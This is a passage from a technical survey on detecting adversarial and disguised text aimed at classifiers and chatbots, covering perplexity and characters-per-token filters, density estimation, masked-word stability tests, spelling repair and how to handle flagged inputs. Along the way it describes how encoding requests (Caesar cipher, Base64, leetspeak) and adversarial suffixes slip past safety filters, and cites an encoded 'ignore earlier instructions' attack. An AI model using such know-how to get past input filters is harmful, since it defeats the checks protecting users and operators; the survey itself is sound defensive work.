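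The best windowed filter reached an F1 score of 74 out of 100, only a little better than the 67 that flagging every prompt would have scored on this evenly split set. The running total reached 82 and placed 79.6% of its alarms inside the added string, compared with 17% to 46% for the windowed filters. A single typo is unlikely to set it off, since a few uncertain tokens would not produce a lasting rise.

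### Counting characters per token

An attacker can also encode the whole request instead of adding a string to it, for example by replacing every letter with the one three places later in the alphabet (a Caesar cipher). Many language models can decode such text, but the safety filter that screens their input may not recognise the request.

In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) propose a detector that needs only a tokenizer. A tokenizer has a token for "dream", for example, but splits "guhdp", which is "dream" with each letter shifted three places in the alphabet, into shorter pieces. The detector flags a prompt if it has too few characters per token.

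The example is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer turns the English text into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. The enciphered passage is the same length but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92 characters per token, so the detector passes the original and flags the enciphered version.

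This score and perplexity are sensitive to different things. Attack programs like GCG build their strings from whole vocabulary tokens, many of them long, so "tutorial matching sentence fiction" has an ordinary number of characters per token. Enciphered text doesn't always have high perplexity. When Zychlinski and Kainan compared encoded prompts with ordinary ones using three small language models, perplexity alone didn't clearly separate them. One reason may be that some encodings, such as binary, use only zeros, ones and spaces, so a model has few tokens to choose from and can guess the next one fairly well.

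### What the 99% accuracy measures

The researchers collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each one in five ways: in binary, in Base64 (a standard way to write data as letters and digits), with the Caesar cipher, backwards, and in "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. Together with the originals, this gave about 120,000 texts. The detector classified 99.7% to 99.9% of them correctly, depending on the tokenizer.

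Five texts in six were encoded, so a program that flagged everything would have been about 83% accurate. The results for each encoding are more informative, because each is based on equal numbers of encoded and ordinary prompts. The last column of the table is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Tokenizer | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy, four encodings | Accuracy, reversed text | Ordinary prompts flagged (estimate) |
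|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 1.2% |

For any one tokenizer, the accuracy is the same for binary code, Base64, the Caesar cipher and leetspeak. Most likely, the detector caught almost every encoded text and all its errors were on ordinary prompts, which are the same in each comparison. If so, an error rate of 0.4% over the whole test set means that it wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the ordinary prompts, which make up half the set. If one prompt in a thousand were an encoded attack, there would be about eight false alarms for each real attack. This is far fewer than the windowed perplexity filter's 90, though the two figures come from different prompts.

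Zychlinski and Kainan chose each threshold from a plot of the results on the encoded and ordinary texts, and they report no separate test set. This can overstate the detector's performance, but the effect is probably small because each threshold is a single number chosen using 120,000 texts. A more serious concern is that ordinary prompts elsewhere may not resemble these seven English datasets.

The larger limitation is that every attacked text was encoded from beginning to end. Even the leetspeak altered much more of the text than a spammer's "V1agra" does. The program replaced nine different letters wherever they occurred, so "I have a dream" became "1 h4v3 4 dr34m".

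The 613-character King passage would have to take 210 tokens, 82 more than it does now, to fall below 2.92 characters per token. If each misspelled word adds three tokens, as "beuatiful" did earlier, an attacker could misspell 27 of the passage's 114 words without being flagged. In the arithmetic problems that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues altered, typos in one word in ten lengthened the text by only 5%. An attack that needs one or two edits would not noticeably change the score.

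### Short stretches, honest codes and other scripts

For prompts that are only partly encoded, Zychlinski and Kainan suggest sliding a window over the tokens, and they show one example with a window of five. They give no error rates, and a simple calculation suggests that this method would raise many false alarms. With the space before each word included, as in GPT-4o's tokenizer, "beuatiful in" has 13 characters. If it takes five tokens, it scores 2.6 characters per token, below the threshold of 2.92. The harmless words "if I go to a" also have 13 characters and take five tokens, so they get the same score.

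A longer window would average out runs of short words, but it would also dilute the effect of a short disguised passage. A defender could instead score each word separately. That would in effect count the words that the tokenizer splits, and it would raise the same false alarms on surnames and drug names as any other count of unfamiliar words.

Harmless prompts also contain strings that no tokenizer has a single token for. In *CASHEWS* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious software packages, "Hello World" takes two tokens (5.5 characters per token), while the shorter identifier "_0x50e6" takes six (1.2 characters per token). A programmer who pastes in a page of such code for debugging could trigger the detector without trying to disguise anything.

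Encoded text can be harmless too. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a safety filter for AI agents, gives examples that pair attacks with harmless requests of the same form. One attack hides "crack password" by inserting stray characters into both words, and the harmless request paired with it asks about the delivery of "order A7B3D". Another pair consists of two requests to decode Base64 text, which is an instruction to ignore earlier instructions in the attack and "Hello World" in the harmless request.

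In *SkillGate* (2026), most false positives were files that included encoded text for ordinary reasons. The detector checks the instruction files that people write for coding agents, using a set of rules followed by a language model that judges the suspicious cases. It wrongly flagged about 17 of 1,500 harmless files (1.1%), and about 13 of those 17 contained Base64 in code examples or technical documentation.

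Ordinary text in some languages can also look encoded. A Chinese character often stands for a word or a large part of one, so even common Chinese words are only a character or two long. Chinese text therefore has few characters per token, and the threshold for English can't be used to distinguish it from a cipher. Arabic caused the same problem in Zychlinski and Kainan's tests.

Their solution is to run a second tokenizer first, the one from GPT-2, an older model trained mostly on English. It often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens, none of which stands for the character on its own. If a program turns each token back into text separately, it gets at least one meaningless symbol per token. The Chinese for "how are you", 你好吗, has three characters but takes six GPT-2 tokens, so the separate pieces add up to at least six symbols. The detector compares the two lengths:

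$$r = \frac{\text{total length of the separately decoded tokens}}{\text{length of the original text}}.$$

For text in plain Latin letters and digits, including Base64 and leetspeak, $r$ is 1, and the detector applies the threshold for characters per token. For Chinese or Arabic, $r$ is greater than 1, and the detector does not treat few characters per token as a sign of disguise.

This stops the false alarms on Chinese and Arabic but leaves the detector with no test for disguised text in those scripts. Zychlinski and Kainan left out such attacks because they saw no firm evidence that the attacks work. The second tokenizer doesn't help with languages such as Finnish or Swahili, which use Latin letters but tend to break into shorter pieces than English. Each of these languages would need its own threshold.

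## Scoring the target model's own reaction

Surnames, program code and foreign languages set off many of the detectors described so far because they look unusual, even when the target model handles them well. A defender can avoid some of these false alarms by examining how the target responds to a text. Frequency-guided substitution and RTD-Guard partly do this by comparing the target's confidence before and after changing suspicious words. Other detectors examine the numbers the target computes internally, or change words throughout the text and count how often the target's answer changes.

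### Unfamiliar text and adversarial text

Text is out of distribution if it differs in kind from the text in a model's training data. A news item is out of distribution for a classifier trained on film reviews, even though nobody has tampered with it. If adversarial text were just one kind of out-of-distribution text, any detector of out-of-distribution text would catch it.

Chiang and Lee (2022) compared out-of-distribution and adversarial texts in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*. They used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers of film reviews and news items. Most tests used 500 ordinary texts, 500 from a different dataset and 500 that an attack had successfully altered. The attacks were the four word-level ones used to test RTD-Guard: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj.

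They first measured how closely each text's vocabulary resembled the average training text. Out-of-distribution texts usually resembled it much less than ordinary texts did, but for some pairs of datasets they resembled it as closely or more so. The attacks had changed less than a quarter of the words, so the attacked texts scored about the same as ordinary ones, and no threshold on this score would have separated the two.

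For their second comparison, Chiang and Lee looked inside the model. BERT processes a text in twelve layers, each of which computes a new list of 768 numbers to represent each token. For each layer, Chiang and Lee fitted a statistical distribution to the representations of training texts and calculated how probable other texts were under it. Out-of-distribution texts stood out from the first layer, and the second layer separated them best. Attacked texts looked ordinary until the tenth layer, where they abruptly began to stand out, and the last layer was usually best for detecting them.

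Finally, they looked at the probability the classifier gave its answer. It was close to 1 for almost all ordinary texts. For attacked texts, it ranged from 1 down to the lowest possible value (0.5 with two possible answers, 0.25 with four). Attack programs normally stop as soon as the answer changes, so many attacked texts lie just past the point where the wrong answer overtakes the right one. Low confidence is therefore partly a sign that the attacker stopped early. Low confidence was a poor sign of out-of-distribution text, because the classifiers were sometimes very confident about kinds of text they had never seen.

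None of the attacks in this study misspelled words, so applying its results to OOV noise requires inference. A text full of misspellings contains many fragments that rarely occur together in training text, so it would probably stand out in the early layers, as out-of-distribution text does. A long review with one or two chosen typos consists almost entirely of normal tokens, so it would probably look ordinary until the late layers, where the model forms its answer.

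If so, a detector that uses the late layers has an advantage over a word count. An accidental typo that doesn't change the answer should also have little effect on the late layers, so it should seldom cause a false alarm. Mixed reviews are more likely to cause one, because a classifier may be unsure about "beautifully shot but dull" even if no one has altered it.

Chiang and Lee use the early layers to set aside out-of-distribution texts, then look for low confidence among the rest. A defender could use the same first step to recognise unfamiliar subjects, which cause many of the false alarms in a count of OOV words. But the two steps are harder to combine than their separate results suggest. Chiang and Lee set both thresholds using only ordinary texts, allowing each to flag 5% of them. In tests with 500 texts per group, the method then sorted between 53% and 91% of texts into the right one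 of the three groups, compared with 33% for guessing.

### Looking for thin regions

Fitting a distribution to ordinary texts and flagging whatever falls where few of them lie is called density estimation. Yoo and colleagues developed a version that uses the target's representation of the text just before the final answer. Call this representation $z$, and let it contain $P$ numbers. For each possible answer $k$, the defender calculates the mean $\mu_k$ of the training texts' representations and their covariance $\Sigma_k$, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. Under a normal distribution, the log density of a new text is

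$$\log p(z \mid k) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma_k| - \tfrac{P}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The detector sets $k$ to the target's answer and flags the text if the log density is below a threshold. For example, an adversarial review that the target classifies as negative should look unlike the training reviews that really were negative.

Once $k$ is fixed, only the first term depends on the text. It measures the squared distance from the mean, in standard deviations. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A text that is 1 above the mean on both has a squared distance of $(1/2)^2 + (1/0.5)^2 = 4.25$. A text that is 2 above the mean on the first number and at the mean on the second has a squared distance of 1, so the detector scores it as more normal.

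This calculation easily goes wrong with real representations. A covariance for 768 numbers has 295,296 separate entries, and Yoo and colleagues estimated it from a sample of 8,000 training texts. In some directions the estimated variance was as small as $10^{-12}$, which corresponds to a standard deviation of one millionth. An error of 0.001 in the mean along such a direction would count as a thousand standard deviations. The training texts also include outliers, which pull the mean towards them and inflate the covariance.

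Yoo and colleagues' detector, robust density estimation (RDE), deals with these problems in two steps. It first uses kernel PCA to compress each representation to the 100 numbers that capture most of the variation. It then looks for the most compact cluster containing slightly more than half of the training texts, and calculates the mean and covariance from that cluster alone. Fitting takes about 25 seconds. On restaurant reviews from Yelp, with BERT as the target and a false positive rate of 10%, the simple version caught 41% of TextFooler's attacks and RDE caught 98%. The gain was smaller on IMDB's film reviews, from 86% to 97%.

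The benchmark that Yoo and colleagues released with the detector covers four attacks, four text sets and four target models. They tested RDE on the two strongest targets, BERT and RoBERTa, and compared detectors by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked text is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. RDE had a higher AUC than perplexity, frequency-guided substitution and the simple version of density estimation in 29 of 30 combinations.

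Low confidence is a useful baseline because the defender can measure it without extra work. The table compares the AUCs that Chiang and Lee found for it with those for RDE, with BERT as the target. The two sets of AUCs come from different samples of attacked texts from the same benchmark, so small differences mean little.

| Texts | Attack | Low confidence: AUC | RDE: AUC | RDE: attacks caught at 10% false positives |
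|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | TextFooler | 0.98 | 0.98 | 97% |
| IMDB | PWWS | 0.98 | 0.95 | 88% |
| IMDB | BAE | 0.97 | 0.97 | 94% |
| IMDB | TF-adj | 0.82 | 0.99 | 99% |
| AG-News | TextFooler | 0.97 | 0.97 | 96% |
| AG-News | PWWS | 0.94 | 0.95 | 89% |
| AG-News | BAE | 0.89 | 0.97 | 97% |
| AG-News | TF-adj | 0.88 | 0.98 | 98% |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 0.90 | 0.88 | 66% |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 0.88 | 0.87 | 54% |
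| SST-2 | BAE | 0.75 | 0.81 | 48% |

Low confidence detected TextFooler and PWWS attacks about as well as RDE did. RDE's advantage was clearest against TF-adj. On the short reviews of SST-2, RDE missed between a third and half of the attacks, and frequency-guided substitution caught more of the PWWS attacks (80%) than RDE did. On the longer texts, RTD-Guard, which needs no access to the target's representations, has higher published catch rates than RDE in 11 of 12 comparisons.

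These catch rates include only successful attacks. When Yoo and colleagues added failed attempts, the AUC dropped sharply for BAE and TF-adj, which fail often. This is expected because a failed attempt leaves the target's answer correct and may leave its representation ordinary too. A defender who only wants to prevent wrong answers can accept this, but one who also wants to know when somebody is probing the system needs a detector that uses the text as well.

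RDE is also less precise when attacks are rare. TF-adj changed BERT's answer on only 11% of IMDB reviews, so one test had about nine ordinary texts for every attacked one. RDE still caught 98.8% of the attacks, but its F1 score fell from 95.0 to 73.7, which implies that about four in ten alarms were false.

Yoo and colleagues also tested RDE on 3,000 texts altered by Pruthi's misspelling attack. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.93 on IMDB and AG-News, depending on the target, somewhat lower than the 0.94 to 0.99 for word-level synonym attacks on the same datasets. Perplexity's AUC was only 0.55 on IMDB reviews altered to attack BERT, hardly better than guessing. So a few typos that barely change the perplexity of a long text can still leave the target in a detectably unusual state. However, AUC doesn't measure how many attacks the detector would catch at a false positive rate low enough for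 everyday use.

### Rebuilding the text word by word

A defender can also disturb the text and measure how stable the target's answer is. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, do this with a detector called MLMD. It masks one word at a time and has RoBERTa suggest three words for the gap. It puts each suggestion into the text and runs the target on the result. Write $u_{ij}$ for the version in which suggestion $j$ replaces word $i$. For a text of $n$ words with $k$ suggestions each, the anomaly score is the share of versions that change the target's answer $F(x)$:

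$$S(x) = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\big[F(u_{ij}) \neq F(x)\big],$$

where the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for a changed answer and 0 otherwise. Ordinary texts mostly score close to 0, because replacing one word with something plausible seldom changes the answer.

The misspelled review "A triumph, relentless and beuatiful in its downbeat darkness" has nine words, so with three suggestions per word there are 27 versions. If only the three suggestions for "beuatiful" restore the correct answer, the score is 3/27, or 0.11. In a 200-word review, the same three changes would give 3/600, or 0.005, which is hard to distinguish from the score of an ordinary text. To detect a single typo in a long text, MLMD therefore needs replacements elsewhere to change the answer too, which is more likely when the wrong answer leads by only a small margin.

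Much the same group reduced the heavy computation this method requires in 2025. Zhang and colleagues first identified in hindsight which words had mattered, dropping every word whose replacements had changed the answer in at most one of three versions. This removed at least 70% of the words and lowered the F1 score by no more than 0.9%.

A working detector has to find the important words in advance. The cheaper version, GradMLMD, does this with gradients, which show how the target's output would respond to small changes in its input. If $e_t$ is the list of numbers that represents word $t$ at the input, and $L$ is the target's loss (a measure of how far its output is from complete confidence in its answer), the importance of the word is

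$$I_t = \lVert \nabla_{e_t} L \rVert_2.$$

A single backward pass through the model gives this value for every word. GradMLMD then masks and rebuilds only the top 30%. The words it skips overlapped by 86% on average with those the hindsight test had dropped. In 43 of the 48 combinations of dataset, target and attack, GradMLMD's F1 score was at most 0.5% below MLMD's. One of the exceptions was PWWS against an older type of classifier on AG-News, where the score was 1.1% lower.

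The table shows the share of texts each detector classified correctly, with BERT as the target and equal numbers of attacked and ordinary texts. DeepWordBug, like TextBugger, mainly alters characters, and it is designed to make few edits. The "mask only" rows show GradMLMD without RoBERTa's suggestions, so the target classifies texts with gaps in them.

| Texts and detector | PWWS (words) | TextFooler (words) | TextBugger (characters) | DeepWordBug (characters) |
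|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, MLMD | 95.9% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| AG-News, GradMLMD | 95.9% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| AG-News, mask only | 90.3% | 94.7% | 90.1% | 87.8% |
| IMDB, MLMD | 94.3% | 94.6% | 95.5% | 93.4% |
| IMDB, GradMLMD | 94.3% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| IMDB, mask only | 92.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% | 90.2% |

Misspellings were almost as easy to detect as synonyms, and on IMDB the detectors did best against TextBugger. DeepWordBug was the hardest attack to detect in every row, and RoBERTa's suggestions helped most against it. Short texts were again a problem. On SST-2, GradMLMD classified 83% to 87% of texts correctly in tests with TextFooler, depending on the target model.

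If a detector is 95% accurate on both attacked and ordinary texts, and one input in a thousand is an attack, it raises more than 50 false alarms for each attack it catches. The researchers also chose the thresholds that worked best on sets that included attacked texts. A defender without such examples would have to set the threshold using ordinary traffic, as with a word count.

The ordinary texts in these tests came from the standard datasets with no typos added, so the results don't show how MLMD handles a customer complaint with three misspelled words. In principle, it should pass the complaint if the target's answer is stable, and that would be its greatest advantage over a dictionary check. A defender could easily test this by adding random typos to ordinary texts, keeping those that the target still classifies correctly, and counting how many MLMD flags.

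### Measuring movement instead of changed answers

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity*, presented at AAAI 2026, combines the two approaches. It masks important words, as GradMLMD does, but measures how far masking each one moves the target's internal representation. Attackers choose words for their effect, and the method relies on those words having an unusually strong influence on the representation.

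A representation can change a lot without changing the answer, so this measure keeps information that MLMD discards. It could be particularly useful for a long text with two altered words, either of which is enough to mislead the target. Replacing only one would leave the wrong answer in place, so MLMD would detect no change, but the representation might still move noticeably. However, the defender needs access to the target's internal representations.

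### Access and cost

The table compares the other methods on a 200-word text. The runs are in addition to the one that produces the target's answer.

| Method | What the defender needs from the target | Extra runs | Data needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Probability of its answer | None | Ordinary texts, to set the threshold |
| Early-layer check (Chiang and Lee) | Representations in the second layer | None | 4,000 training texts per answer |
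| RDE (Yoo and colleagues) | Representations just before the answer | None | 8,000 training texts |
| MLMD | Its answer | 200 of RoBERTa, 600 of the target | Ordinary and attacked texts, to set the threshold |
| GradMLMD | Its answer and gradients | 60 of RoBERTa, 180 of the target and one backward pass | Ordinary and attacked texts, to set the threshold |

Using one suggestion per word instead of three would cut GradMLMD's runs of the target model from 180 to 60, and Zhang and colleagues found that this weakened detection only slightly. The runs are independent, so a defender with enough hardware can do many of them at once, which shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the total amount of computation.

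Access to the classifier may limit the choice of method before computation does. A company that rents its classifier from a provider usually sees only the answer and perhaps a probability, which rules out RDE and GradMLMD. A company that runs its own classifier can calculate the confidence and RDE scores for every input with very little extra computation, and use repeated runs only for texts that already look suspicious.

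All of these tests used classifiers with two or four possible answers. A chatbot can word the same reply in many ways, so a defender who counts changed answers would first need a way to decide whether two replies differ in substance. MLMD would be easier to apply to a narrower decision, such as whether the chatbot refuses a request. Density estimation needs no list of answers if the defender fits one distribution to all ordinary prompts. But those prompts cover far more subjects than film reviews do, so a harmless request on a rare subject could also fall in a low-density region.

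## What to do with a flagged text

The operator of a detector can reject a flagged text, ask the sender to rephrase it, pass it to a human reviewer, or repair the suspicious words and continue. The choice depends mostly on how many of the alarms are real and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $q$ be the share of alarms that are real, $C_a$ the cost of letting an attack through and $C_h$ the cost of turning away an honest text. Rejecting every flagged text is better than letting them all through when

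$$q\,C_a > (1-q)\,C_h.$$

In the earlier example with one attack in a thousand inputs, about 1% of the alarms were real. Rejecting every flagged text would then make sense only if an attack did at least 99 times as much harm as a mistaken rejection. That may be true for an email that could make an assistant reveal a passport number, but it is unlikely for a film review.

### Discard, ask or review

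Discarding a flagged text suits a system that analyzes many texts together and doesn't have to reply to each sender. Yoo and colleagues have in mind companies that classify reviews to learn what their customers think. An attacker isn't one of those customers, so including the attacker's text would distort the result even if it were classified correctly.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 genuine reviews are positive, and an attacker adds 100 negative ones, altered so that the classifier labels them positive. The company would count 700 positive reviews out of 1,100, or 64%. If it repaired the altered reviews and classified them correctly, it would count 600 out of 1,100, or 55%. To get the true figure of 60%, it must discard the altered reviews. Discarding flagged texts would be a bad policy for complaints or requests for help, where each text matters to the person who sent it.

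Asking the sender to rephrase works in a live conversation or on a web form. An honest writer can correct "beuatiful" in seconds, and an attacker who corrects it removes the alteration. The system can also suggest a correction and let the sender decide, which protects names that the checker doesn't know. It should save the sender's answer so that a customer with an unlisted surname doesn't have to keep confirming it.

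A human reviewer can usually supply the right answer without working out whether anybody attacked the system, because adversarial text, by definition, keeps its original meaning for a reader. But the detector in the earlier example raised 9,383 alarms per 100,000 inputs, which would take 156 hours to review at a minute each. Human review is practical when alarms are rare, or for the few cases where a wrong answer would do real damage, such as closing someone's account.

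### What a rejection shows the attacker

An attacker can tell from a rejection that an attempt failed, and from an ordinary reply that it got past the detector. If a detector catches 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts and a 90% chance within 22. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who learns from failures may do better than this.

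*MalProtect* (2023) describes experiments in which attackers who saw only a malware detector's output kept altering their programs at random. On average, more than 70% of the programs eventually evaded detection. Asking a user to rephrase similarly reveals to an attacker that the text was flagged, and highlighting the suspicious word reveals more. Silently discarding the text reveals the least, but a chatbot has to reply.

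Repeated attempts can also reveal an attack. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of past queries and looking for sequences that seem to be building an attack. Charmer, the character-level attack described earlier, would produce a conspicuous sequence. To choose one edit to a film review, it tests about 214 positions on average and then 1,120 altered versions, so the target receives more than 1,300 nearly identical reviews, which hardly any honest user would send.

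Once the system recognises the sequence, it can block the sender, who then has to open another account to continue, as *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out. But Chen and colleagues also devised attacks that get around a query history. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), later systems that reject queries resembling earlier ones are vulnerable to an attack adapted to those systems. An attacker who has a copy of the target model can also prepare the text on that copy, so that the operator receives only the finished version.

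### Restoring disguised words

Papers on word-level attacks often dismiss misspellings as a solved problem. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) write that a simple spelling checker can defend a model against character-level attacks, but they do not test this. If they were right, a defender could repair every input and would have little need to detect misspellings.

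Some of the best support for repair comes from spam. Lee and Ng (2005), in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, built a program that looks for the text a spammer most probably had in mind. If $o$ is the text as it arrived and $x$ a possible original, the program chooses

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x P(x)\,P(o \mid x).$$

The first factor favours common words from a dictionary of 45,475. The second measures how likely a spammer is to turn $x$ into $o$ by replacing letters with characters that look or sound similar, inserting stray characters, or dropping letters. The program therefore restores "mortg3ge" to "mortgage" rather than "mortgege", which isn't a word. It can also rejoin words that the spammer has split with spaces, which a word-by-word checker can't do.

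Lee and Ng trained the program on only 160 lines of spam. On 606 new lines, it restored 796 of 849 disguised words, or 93.8%. It also restored 59 of 60 disguised spellings of "Viagra", but changed "viaverga" to "via verge".

The same program also damaged words that nobody had disguised. It got 263 of the test's 4,805 words wrong, and only 53 of those were disguised, so it garbled about 5% of the undisguised words. "Caliphate" became "calibrate", "dieting" became "editing", and "kournikova", a tennis player's surname, became "our nikolai". A second version, which could also accept words outside the dictionary, garbled fewer undisguised words (3.7%) but restored fewer disguised ones (92.0%). These errors matter little to a spam filter as long as they don't produce words like "Viagra", and Lee and Ng saw no case in which they did. They matter more to a program that answers questions about the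 text, because it may need a word that was garbled, such as Kournikova's name.

Lee and Ng had hoped that recognising a disguise would be easier than undoing it, but they found it harder. They trained a simple classifier on four measurements, including the number of words outside the dictionary and the number of symbols inside words. It classified 70% of lines correctly on a test set in which half the lines were disguised. Judging by the published errors, it flagged about 16% of the ordinary lines and missed about 44% of the disguised ones. A version of the restoration program that compared the two explanations, disguised or ordinary, classified 84% correctly.

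They blamed the result on the unusual words, emoticons and web addresses in ordinary mail, and concluded that a filter should decode the text instead of only detecting the disguise. The result is a fair warning about crude counts, but it is weaker evidence against detection in general, because the classifier was trained on only 100 lines and had no list of the words spammers hide. Proofpoint's detector, which had such a list, did much better a year later.

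### A word recogniser and its three fallbacks

The spammers in that test were trying to get past ordinary filters. Pruthi and colleagues set a harder test, in which the attacker searched for typos that would still mislead BERT after a program had repaired the text.

Their word recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" look identical in this form, so swapping inner letters has no effect on the recogniser. For other typos, it uses the rest of the sentence to predict the intended word. It knows only 10,000 frequent words from the film reviews and returns UNK for anything else, which leaves the system with three options:

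- **Pass the word on.** BERT receives the word as typed, including any misspelling.
- **Use a neutral word.** The system substitutes a word such as "a", which occurs about equally often in positive and negative reviews.
- **Ask a larger model.** A second recogniser, trained on a larger collection of film reviews and with nearly eight times the vocabulary, makes its own guess.

The table gives BERT's accuracy on film reviews when the attacker could choose the most damaging edit. In the last two columns, the attacker could also choose the type of edit, including replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key. After the Deadline is an ordinary spelling checker, the best free one the researchers found.

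| Repair before BERT | No attack | One swap | One drop | One addition | Any one edit | Any two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 64.1% | 59.2% | 46.2% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 89.0% | 84.5% | 73.0% | 77.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, pass on | 89.8% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 70.4% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, larger model | 89.3% | 89.1% | 79.3% | 76.5% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
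| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3% | 88.3% | 81.1% | 78.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Swaps did no damage with the neutral word, and BERT kept most of its accuracy against drops and additions. The larger model repaired words more accurately, getting 6.9% of them wrong compared with 10.6% for the neutral word, but it protected BERT slightly less well against most attacks. A wrong guess from the larger model can be any of thousands of words, so an attacker can search for a typo that produces a harmful one, which the neutral word prevents.

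An ordinary spell checker can help the attacker. When the attack added one letter, a checker called After the Deadline lowered a whole-word classifier's accuracy from 60.0% to 55.6%. Nearly every such typo became UNK without the checker, but the checker presumably turned some of them into real words with the wrong meaning.

Replacing unknown words with a neutral word can also lower accuracy on unattacked text. In paraphrase detection with BERT, the recogniser replaced correctly spelled names, and accuracy on unattacked sentence pairs fell from 89.0% to 84.0%. Passing unknown words on unchanged kept it at 89.0%, and accuracy after one adversarial edit was still 84.5%. A defender whose texts contain many names should therefore prefer to pass unknown words on.

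### Giving similar spellings one code

The attacker needs a typo that changes the classifier's input. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) makes such typos rare by giving words with similar spellings the same code. The classifier processes only these codes, both in training and in use.

The system assigns a code to each of the 100,000 most frequent words in a large collection of English, and the classifier reads the codes instead of the words. "At" and "abet" can both become "aet" with one edit, so the system could give them the same code. If it gives them different codes, "aet" gets the code for "at", the more frequent word, and a typo in "abet" can then change the classifier's input. A string that isn't one edit away from any listed word gets a code for unknown words.

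Sharing codes makes the input more stable but discards information. If every word had the same code, no typo could have any effect, and the classifier would be useless. Jones and colleagues therefore group words into clusters $C$ that maximise

$$\Phi(C) = \gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C) + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C).$$

Stability is minus the average number of codes that a word and its typos can receive, weighted by how often the word occurs. Fidelity is a penalty for giving different words the same code, and the penalty is larger when several of those words are common. The setting $\gamma$, 0.3 in the paper, controls how much fidelity counts.

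Suppose a language has only two words, "at" and "abet", and "at" is nine times as frequent. With separate codes, "at" always receives one code and "abet" can receive two, so stability is −(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) = −1.1, and fidelity is 0. With a shared code, stability rises to −1 and fidelity falls to −0.18. If stability is weighted 0.7 and fidelity 0.3, the total is −0.77 for separate codes and −0.754 for a shared one. The shared code has the higher total, so the method would give both words the same code.

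In their tests, the attacker could make one edit to each word but could not change its first or last letter. "The movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 altered versions under this rule. The codes reduce so many versions to so few inputs that a program can check nearly all of them. For 66% of the film reviews in SST-2, every altered version produced the same codes.

Across six classification tasks, BERT with these codes classified 71.3% of texts correctly under every permitted alteration. Pruthi's recogniser reached only 35.3% accuracy under attack on the same tasks, even though the attack tried just a small fraction of the alterations. But the codes reduced accuracy on unaltered text from 86.2% to 76.1%. That is a large loss if attacks are rare, so it may be better to use the codes only on flagged texts. The detector would have to score each text before encoding in any case, because the codes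 remove the misspellings it relies on.

### When the attacker ignores the limits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested both defences on film reviews with Charmer. They first applied five limits from the earlier work: Charmer could not change the first letter of a word, the last letter, or any word shorter than four letters, and it could make only one change per word, using only lowercase English letters. Under these limits, it succeeded on 0.96% of the reviews protected by robust encodings. When they lifted only the restriction to lowercase letters, it succeeded on 98.09%.

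Lifting the limit on first letters instead raised the attack's success rate to 88.93%, and lifting the one on last letters raised it to 71.72%. The limits on short words and repeated changes mattered little. Even with all five limits in force, Charmer's attacks on Pruthi's recogniser succeeded 70.34% of the time. The recogniser did much better in Pruthi's own tests, partly because those attacks made only one or two edits, while Charmer could make up to ten.

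Jones and colleagues' guarantee was correct for the alterations they considered. But the limits on those alterations keep every word readable, and an attacker only needs the sentence to stay readable. The results therefore contradict the claim that a spelling checker stops these attacks, at least for checkers of this kind.

A system could use a detector for unusual characters and robust encodings for typos. Symbols and capital letters in the middle of a word, which the lowercase limit had excluded, are easy for a detector to find. Robust encodings cope well with inner-letter typos, which look the most like honest mistakes. Altered first letters would remain a problem when they produce real words.

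Repairing a flagged text does not reliably help newer language models. Zhu and colleagues put typos into arithmetic problems and found that correcting them with a spelling checker, the model itself or a stronger model did not consistently restore accuracy. Reducing the weight that a model gave to unusual tokens lowered accuracy on these problems by up to 31 points, apparently because the model had been using the fragments to work out the intended words. Deleting suspicious words could therefore do more harm than the typos.

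For flagged requests to a chatbot, it seems safer to keep the original text and use the repaired version as a check. If the chatbot gives the same answer to both, the typo probably didn't matter. If the answers differ, the system can ask the sender or a reviewer.

A language model can also explain its repairs, but the explanation may be wrong. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) reports that such repairs substantially reduced the success of attacks. In one of its examples, the model labelled "gurl" an intentional misspelling, "likely to bypass child safety content filters". Many people write "gurl" for fun, and the spelling alone doesn't reveal a motive. A reviewer who reads that explanation may suspect an innocent writer of serious wrongdoing.

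### Who gets flagged by mistake

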